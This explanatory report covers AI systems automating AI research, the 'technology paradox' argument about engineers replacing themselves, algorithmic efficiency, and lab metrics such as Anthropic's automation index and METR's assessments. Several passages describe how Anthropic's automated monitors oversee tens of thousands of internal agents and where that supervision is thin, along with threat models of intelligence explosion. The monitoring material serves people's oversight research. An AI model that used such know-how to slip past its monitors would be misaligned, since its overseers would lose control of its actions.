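# AI researchers who automate their own work: the "technology paradox" and the pace of AI progress

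## How AI systems are built and what efficiency means

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering that people used to do. The leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already give their own models a growing share of this work, especially coding, while their staff continue to improve those models. The "technology paradox" is a label for the argument that people who make AI cheaper, faster and more capable speed up the development of systems that may replace them. To judge this argument, a reader needs to know roughly what AI laboratories do, how they use their computing power ("compute"), and what it means to get more out of it.

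*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of building AI into two jobs that exist at most large developers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments for crashes, look for bugs, build datasets and find ways to make everything run faster. The jobs overlap, and the report warns that there is little research on how the work is divided in practice.

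### From raw data to a finished model

The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that learn to predict the next fragment of a text. To build one, engineers first collect very large quantities of text and code and filter out the poor material. They also create some of the data, including text written by older models and simulated environments in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Choosing data carefully can reduce the amount a model needs to process. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach compares GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with a later replication that matched its accuracy on one standard test after processing less than a third as much text. Part of that reduction came from not running the same text through the model many times.

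Researchers also propose changes to the method, such as a new arrangement of the network or a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. They try these on small models first because a full-size trial costs too much. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a small-scale version of this stage. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time on eight graphics chips. One early entrant introduced an optimiser named Muon, which the developers of the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted, according to a note on the contest by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Other changes work only at the model size where they were found.

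Engineers then do the large run, called pre-training, in which a big cluster of chips sets the parameters of the full-size model. They follow its progress by the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant, so engineers train it further in a stage called post-training. They use examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

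Post-training can matter more than pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text straight after pre-training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measurements show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text for this test.

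Before release, staff test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, and designing those tests is itself research. Other engineers make inference, which means running the finished model, more efficient. They rewrite low-level code, store numbers at lower precision and move less data between chip and memory, so that the same hardware can handle more requests.

### Training, experiments and inference

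In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an economic model of AI progress, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses of compute: training compute for a model's final run, experimental compute for trying things out, and inference compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies and found that final runs made up less than half of that spending at each.

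| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the gap in actual calculations is probably smaller. Still, a published figure for a model's "training compute" usually leaves out most of what the model cost to develop. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives an example. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to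 a projected $9 billion.

Customers are the more visible users of inference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, puts OpenAI's spending on inference at $1.8 billion in 2024, and its *Can AI companies become profitable* attributes about $4 billion to August through December 2025. Laboratories also use inference themselves, as their staff run models to write code and carry out experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any laboratory spends on inference for research, so outsiders cannot tell how large the share is now.

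### Algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory needed 100 units of compute to reach some level last year and needs 50 now, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Better chips do not count towards algorithmic efficiency because they increase the supply of compute, not what can be done with each unit. At least in the simplest version of the theory, compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so doubling efficiency has the same effect on a training run as doubling compute.

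GPT-2 is the usual example. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every nine months.

The 700-fold gain is in training time on a given chip, which is a looser measure than training compute. It agrees with a calculation by Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's co-authors, which METR reports as a 707-fold gain in elapsed time on fixed hardware. Whitfill's total includes software that gets more operations per second out of the same chip. The number of operations needed fell more slowly, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, so the gain in compute, counted as operations, was between 27-fold and 41-fold over the seven years.

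Cost comparisons also reflect cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours for about $73. OpenAI's original run took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. The cost fell about 600-fold because the run was about 55 times shorter and the machines were about 11 times cheaper per hour.

The speedrun's 36 contributors cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.43 between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold gain in 77 steps. METR classified every step and found that original inventions compounded to a 1.6-fold gain, while techniques taken directly from a paper or software library compounded to 6.7-fold. One entrant gained 30% essentially by moving the code to a newly released library.

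Researchers disagree about how far such results carry over to the largest models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Their work implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the key innovations one at a time and surveyed the literature for the others, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. In larger experiments, they traced much of the missing gain to innovations that help more as the training run grows. A laboratory without enough chips for large training runs would benefit little from these innovations.

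For recent models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for pre-training at the largest scale, to 10-fold a year for the whole process. This wide range is unsurprising because analysts cannot observe efficiency at the frontier directly. They usually infer it from the growth in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, and good figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024. Sceptics think the usual estimates are too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose writer disclaims expertise, estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models share.

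### Agents, and two measures of capability

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company had two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work for two weeks on a track of the speedrun in which entrants may change little besides the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect reports that the agents launched about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 hours of chip time, and cut the number of training steps from a human record of 2,990 to 2,930, an improvement of 2%.

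Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale for comparing models over time. Its points have no natural meaning, but differences between known models give a sense of scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The highest score in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A single score hides differences between fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks lower overall but scores 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, so older published scores may not match newer ones exactly (Barry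 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

METR's 50% time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. On METR's original plot, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months. METR revised the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

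Equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

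### Better models or more copies

A laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can use the gain in two ways. Suppose it devotes 100 units of compute a year to training and another 100 to running agents for its own research. It can keep training at 100 units and get a model that would previously have taken 200. Or it can train a model as good as the last one with 50 units and use the other 50 to run 50% more agents. If the improvement lets a smaller model reach the same level, each copy also takes less compute to run.

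Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as *C*<sup>γ</sup> × *K*, where *C* is capability, *K* is the compute for running copies, and γ (gamma) sets how much a better model counts relative to more copies. They take *C* as the exponential of the ECI score, and older research from Epoch AI then implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One extra ECI point is therefore equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. Based on their estimate of the link between compute and the index, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to running two to four times as many copies.

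In the example above, the better model is worth much more than the alternative of 50% more copies. But the result depends on the starting point. If the laboratory had been running its agents on 10 units, the 50 it saved would give it six times as many copies, which would be worth more than the better model. The estimate of γ is also shaky, because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. The formula also implies that enough copies of a weak model can match a strong one at any task, which is doubtful for a task that no single copy can do.

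## The argument step by step, and whether it is a paradox

The argument joins a claim about how AI improves to a claim about what happens to the people who improve it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Engineers make AI more efficient.
2. The added efficiency gives laboratories AI that is more capable or more plentiful.
3. That AI does more of the engineers' own work.
4. The engineers then lose work or pay.
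5. By improving AI, the engineers therefore act against their own interest.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a feedback loop in which engineers improve AI, the AI does some of the engineering, and that engineering improves AI again. The statistician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1965, in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still cleverer machines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They write that many leading researchers expect AI to outdo all earlier technological revolutions because those researchers think it will automate AI research.

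A loop of this kind need not reduce jobs, since it could run for years while laboratories hire more engineers. For there to be a paradox, the engineers must also end up worse off than if they had held back.

### One improvement, followed through the premises

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 engineers and has enough chips to run 1,000 research agents at once. One engineer halves the computing that each agent needs, so the same chips now run 2,000 agents. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

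Her improvement could fall short from the start if the agents that use less computing are also worse. Suppose she saved computing by storing the model's numbers at lower precision, and the share of tasks that an agent completes fell from 50% to 40%. If each agent attempts one task, the laboratory now gets 800 completed tasks instead of 500, a gain of 60% rather than 100%, and the staff have 1,200 failures to catch instead of 500. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists three conditions a proposed change must meet before it feeds back into research: evaluation has to establish that it is an improvement, engineers have to implement it successfully, and it has to matter for later work. Halving the computing an agent uses is easy to evaluate because chip time is easy to measure, but many research ideas are harder to score.

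Next, the laboratory has to use the saving for research. The engineer controls how much computing an agent needs, but her managers decide what happens to the spare chips. If they use them to serve more paying customers, or rent fewer chips, the laboratory will have no more research agents than before. If they put the chips into research, the number of agents could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that software progress could be especially fast because it needs no new chip factories. But the estimate of millions holds only once agents do research at expert level for about what today's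 systems cost to run, and running more agents does not by itself bring them to that level.

This matters for premise 3 because AI can do "more of the engineers' work" in two senses. In the first, AI's share of the total work rises. Suppose the 100 engineers do 100 units of work a week and the 1,000 agents do another 100. Doubling the agents raises AI's share from a half to two thirds, but the engineers still do their 100 units. In the second sense, agents take over tasks that engineers used to do. Extra copies contribute much less to this if no single agent can tell a promising idea from a poor one. The engineer would need to make the agents better, or use the extra agents to find a method that makes them better.

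The extra work may also produce little progress if agents have to wait for chips to run their experiments, or if people cannot review the results quickly enough. The feedback loop also requires the 2,000 agents to help find the next improvement. If they work on features for customers instead, the laboratory gains cheap labour, but that labour does not speed up its AI research.

Engineers can also help AI take over their work without making the AI more efficient. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI needs large amounts of data, which people produce as a by-product of their work. Automation then changes what work people do, and so what data they produce. In this model labour "trains its own replacement". How far automation goes depends on how easily one task can stand in for another and how quickly extra data stops helping. A Harvard Business School AI Institute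 article on a working paper, *Labor as Capital*, gives the example of an AI tool that takes notes in meetings. The tool also records how capable people think through problems, and developers can train a model on that record. Similarly, an engineer who corrects an agent's code every day may contribute to her replacement even if she never makes the agent more efficient.

If the agents do take over some of the engineers' tasks, the laboratory can produce the same research with fewer than 100 engineers, or more research with all of them. Its choice depends on its demand for researchers, which the halved cost alone does not determine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His talk,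 reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, was about jobs in general. AI engineers are a harder case, because their employers build the tools and can change the engineers' work first.

The last step is the claim that the engineer acted against her own interest. This is true only if she would have been better off not making the improvement. But if she had kept it to herself, a colleague or a rival laboratory might well have found it soon. She would then have lost the credit and still faced nearly all of the risk to her job. Her interests also include more than her salary, and she may be motivated by curiosity or a belief that AI will do good.

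### Loops without replacement, and replacement without a loop

Theano, a software library that automated part of AI researchers' own work, did the field a great deal of good. Training a network requires calculating how the loss changes when each parameter changes, a set of numbers known as the gradient. Researchers once worked out the formulas by hand for each family of models and then wrote the code. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes how Theano and its successors automated this work and turned a specialised practice into a widely accessible discipline. The newsletter also describes the present loop of recursive improvement as thousands of specialised tools coordinated by people, rather than one machine that rewrites itself.

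It is just as possible for workers to be replaced without AI progress speeding up. In 2026 the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half of its workforce, including that of a machine-learning engineer who goes by the pseudonym Kenji. Infobae's *Estábamos preparando nuestro reemplazo* (2026) reports that his team had built systems to automate repetitive work, and that he later said they had in a sense been preparing their own replacement. His tools, which included fraud-detection software, may have reduced the need for staff at Block, but they did not help anyone build a better AI model.

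It is also uncertain whether Kenji lost his job because of AI. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let a much smaller team do better work. Dir.bg's *AI инженер изгуби работата си заради технологии, които сам е разработвал* reports two other views. Aaron Zamost, a former communications chief at the company, thinks even Block may not know whether AI is replacing people or is just an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting. Jason Karsh, a former employee, blames organisational problems and excessive hiring. Kenji's case therefore illustrates premise 4 but is weak evidence that the premise is true.

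Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, gives an older example, comparing software engineers to the mechanics who built power looms rather than to the weavers whom the looms displaced. About fifty years after the Luddite uprising, better manufacturing methods let employers put boys and unskilled labourers on machines that had needed well-paid mechanics, and a labour dispute followed. Better machine tools, rather than the looms, had simplified the mechanics' work, and mechanics had built those tools too. So toolmakers can lose out to their own trade's inventions, although fifty years is long enough for most of the early toolmakers to have retired.

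### Compilers and chip-design software

Early programmers wrote their instructions in a computer's numerical code, or in a notation very close to it. A compiler is a program that translates more readable code into those instructions. Grace Hopper developed an early one in 1952, and IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957. The programmers who built compilers automated part of their own trade. Programs became cheaper to write, people wanted many more of them, and the number of programmers grew for decades.

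Compilers even contain a small feedback loop, because many are written in the language that they translate. When a team adds a new way of speeding up code, it can run the compiler on the compiler's own source code and get a faster compiler. The gain ends there, because rebuilding the compiler once more produces an identical program. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this fact to check for errors. The loop stops because a compiler only applies its developers' ideas for making code faster, and a person has to come up with new ones.

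The feedback loop in chip-design software has lasted longer. Engineers drew the layout of the first microprocessors by hand. The Intel 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Programs later took over placing and wiring components, and from the late 1980s they could also turn a written description of what a circuit should do into a design. These programs run on chips, so faster chips speed up the design of the next ones. The largest chips now have well over 100 billion transistors. Each generation also needed new manufacturing methods and a great deal of human engineering, which the software did not supply. Designers moved from drawing shapes to writing descriptions and checking that the result worked. People who could only draw layouts lost their livelihood, but chip design survived as an occupation.

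The programmer still chose what the program should do, and the designer still specified the circuit. The software translated those decisions, and people could check the result. They used the time they saved to make more and better choices, which made their judgement more valuable.

AI agents might take over that judgement as well. An agent that only writes code, as a research engineer does, is like a more powerful compiler. An agent that also picks experiments and interprets the results, as a research scientist does, removes both of the things that made the older cases harmless. The loop no longer depends on a person for the next idea, and the engineers have no obvious higher-level task to move to. They might still find one, but the history of compilers is not evidence that they will.

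People could also hand over their judgement before AI is good at exercising it. In 2021, the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski described an "automation–augmentation paradox", where *augmentation* means using AI to help people rather than replace them. According to the summary of their work in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), automation and augmentation depend on each other, and delegating one task after another can erode the skills people need to use AI well. The paper, which is about social science, expresses doubt that a researcher who has never coded an interview by hand can tell whether an AI has coded one correctly. If AI engineers lost their skills this way, they could become less valuable to employers even if AI progress didn't speed up. Premise 4 would then come true while the loop weakened.

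### Jevons, Solow and the lump of labour

Three older ideas in economics resemble the technology paradox, and people often bring them into discussions of AI and jobs.

The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would not save England's coal, because people would find more uses for the engines (Newport, *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*). A more efficient engine can raise coal consumption only if people use so much more steam power that it outweighs the saving. In the example of the 100 engineers, the laboratory runs twice as many agents, each using half the computing, so its total use of computing stays the same. For a Jevons paradox, that total would have to rise, for example if the laboratory ran 3,000 agents on 50% more chips.

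Some writers use the Jevons paradox to argue that programmers' jobs are safe. Osmani's *The Efficiency Paradox* claims that efficiency has repeatedly revealed demand that was previously too expensive to meet, in coal, computing and cloud services, and that people should now expect the same of knowledge work. This argument against premise 4 has force when a tool makes programmers more productive, because programmers are then the resource being used more efficiently, as coal was. But when engineers make agents cheaper, agents are that resource, and the theory predicts more agents without predicting how many people will work beside them.

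Greater efficiency can also shrink an occupation. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a "technology treadmill" among farmers. The first farmers to adopt a new technology make extra profits for a while. As others adopt it, output rises and prices fall until the extra profit is gone, and farmers who do not keep up leave the business.

The productivity paradox comes from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Jacob explains in *Productivity Paradox* that businesses were spending heavily on information technology while measured output per hour across the economy grew disappointingly slowly. Dreyfuss, Gadson and colleagues report in *The IT Productivity Paradox* that American labour productivity later grew faster, at 2.5% a year in the late 1990s compared with 1.4% from 1972 to 1995.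 The technology paradox instead assumes that AI does raise output. If AI laboratories used agents widely but made little extra progress, as in Solow's puzzle, the loop in premises 1 to 3 would be weak. This possibility more closely resembles the "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more while their field moves no faster.

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that every task a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. Anyone who concludes that engineers will lose work just because agents do more of it commits this fallacy. But growth in the amount of research would not necessarily protect engineers, because agents could do all of the additional work, or engineers could keep their jobs at lower pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite a finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues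 that automation has displaced workers at an increasing rate over the past four decades, and that the creation of new kinds of work has not always kept pace.

### The name, and the word "paradox"

"Technology paradox" is not an established term for this argument, and no author seems to have coined it for that purpose. Others have used the phrase differently. In the late 1990s the economist Stephen Roach used it for the belief that the payoff from information technology was vastly overblown, which is close to Solow's puzzle. *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents his argument. Roach thought that machines could replace clerical staff but that the "cerebral" work of better-paid professionals would be much harder to automate. The argument discussed here depends on Roach being wrong about professional work.

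A third meaning comes from Channing Allen, a co-founder of the website Indie Hackers. His essay there, *The leverage paradox*, argues that new tools make each task easier but force everyone to do more to stay competitive. An aggregator lists it as *The Technology Paradox*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (Akpan and Adebayo, 2025) uses another label for a mixture of greater efficiency, higher resource consumption and worker displacement. None of these is about people speeding up the technology that replaces them.

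"Paradox" is also a loose description, because the five premises could all be true without contradiction. If they were, each engineer would do what was best for her, but the engineers as a group would end up worse off, which is a familiar kind of conflict.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse a conflict of this kind between companies. In their model, a company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The worker then has less to spend, and every company in the market shares the lost sales. Suppose that automating one task saves a company $30 but costs the whole market $50 in sales, split equally among ten companies. The company loses $5 in sales, so automating leaves it $25 better off, whatever its rivals do. If all ten companies automate the same task, each saves $30 and loses $50. They would all be better off if none of them automated, but no company gains by holding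 back alone. A company with no competitors would lose the full $50, so it would not automate the task. In the model, a voluntary agreement to hold back would collapse, because each company would still profit from breaking it. Of the six policies they tested, only a tax on automation corrected the problem.

This explains how engineers could knowingly do something that harms them as a group. The engineer who halves the cost of an agent gets the credit and perhaps a promotion, while any loss of jobs is spread over engineers at every laboratory. But the model is about companies and lost customers, so it is not evidence about researchers. It also applies to engineers only if they lose more as a group than they gain, which depends on what happens to their jobs and pay, and that is unsettled.

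There may also be so few people involved that each one's contribution matters. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". A group that small could slow AI progress if its members all stopped work at once. They could also reach an agreement more easily than many thousands of engineers could, though companies bidding for top researchers would give each of them a strong reason to break it.

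## How much of AI research AI now does

Premise 3 holds that AI does a growing share of the engineers' own work. Laboratories publish striking percentages about this, but AI can "do" a piece of work in several senses. If a training run keeps crashing, the possibilities form a ladder:

- Helping with a task: an engineer asks an AI what an error message means, then finds and fixes the fault herself.
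- Being handed a task: she tells an agent to find the fault, then checks the fix and sends it back if it is wrong.
- Automating a task: agents repair crashes of this kind so reliably that nobody checks.
- Automating a process: agents do everything from the first idea for a training method to its use in a real model, and no person has to connect the steps.
- Building a successor: agents decide what the next model should be, then design, train and test it without people.

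In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work its Claude models lead. Narayanan replied with a note arguing that no step of this kind implies the next. His main evidence comes from ordinary software engineering, where a year earlier many people hoped or feared that engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, and they still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the "interstitial" work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. In an AI laboratory, that might include noticing that two teams' results contradict each other, or suspecting that a surprisingly good score comes from a bug.

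Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more optimistic about the later steps. It argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude already does well. AI may also acquire research judgement over time.

Narayanan is right that one step does not guarantee the next, but we can't tell much from his argument about how long the next one will take. His precedent is also imperfect, because most software companies buy their AI tools, whereas an AI laboratory can train its models on the work its people still do.

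### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company's software could trace to Claude. The software misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically, so people probably typed well under 20%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google.

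The share of code lines written by AI counts every line equally, so it can rise while engineers do as much work as before, just as AI's share of the work rose when the laboratory with 100 engineers doubled its agents. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this objection, noting that AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for some work that would not otherwise have happened, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they do eight times as much research.

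The share of code written by AI also doesn't show whether an engineer dictated each function or only named a goal. Anthropic has better evidence from a Claude model that judged whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without the user correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

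In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, and a Claude judge may share the blind spots of the Claude it judges. Still, it clearly shows an agent being handed a substantial task, though it was the engineer who noticed the problem and decided that it mattered.

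### Anthropic's automation index

The chart that Narayanan discussed shows Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which applies a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to Anthropic's own work. The paper is named after O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found O\*NET's entries too vague to measure the automation of AI R&D, so it listed more than sixty tasks that people do at AI laboratories, such as watching training runs and catching problems. It then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

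| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or help with work that a person mostly drives | under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task under close human direction | roughly 64% to 74% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

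Anthropic reported that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Less than 1% was at level 4 in February, so level 3 accounted for more than 89%. Most of the company's research therefore still happened under close human direction. Even at level 4, a person has to approve the result, so Claude carries out delegated tasks rather than automating them.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic produced these figures by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. It also concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records can mislead human raters too, because agents log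 everything they do, while a decision that two researchers make over lunch may leave no trace.

The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February but needed slightly too much direction to count as leading them, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4 together. Extra work can also distort the index, as it can the code share. If staff give agents thousands of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, the share that AI leads can rise even while people keep all their old tasks.

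Supervision may also be thin. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so "a person supervises" can hardly mean that somebody follows each one. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. These checks are meant to catch threats, not bad research.

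It is unclear what level 5 would be. Mint describes an AI that identifies a problem, works out what needs doing, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, which comes close to automating a whole process. Narayanan reads level 5 as full autonomy on individual tasks, well short of an AI that builds its successor. He expects no sudden change even if the line reaches 100%. On his reading, no level of the index corresponds to either of the last two steps of the ladder.

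### OpenAI's research intern and METR's inspection of Anthropic

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

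The word "intern" is apt because the system still needs a lot of help. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene. That figure leaves out the failures. If, to use invented numbers, agents succeeded at 70 of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 40 of those, the agents finished only 30 of the 100 alone. OpenAI's intern is therefore an AI that people hand tasks to, like Claude at level 4. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

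The one close outside look at a leading laboratory has been METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that AI contributes mostly as a research assistant, though it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

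This is better evidence than a company's own ratings, but readers cannot check much of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

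Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which they thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

### What a 1% speed-up costs

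The share of code AI writes and the level of automation do not measure the value of AI's work. METR tried to estimate that value using the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest directly tests premise 3 because entrants work only on efficiency.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps by the time of the study. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about how long their work took, and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

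METR then let six AI models work on the contest independently, each with up to $10,000 per run for experiments and for running the model itself. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026, so they had to improve on code that people had already made about 30 times faster.

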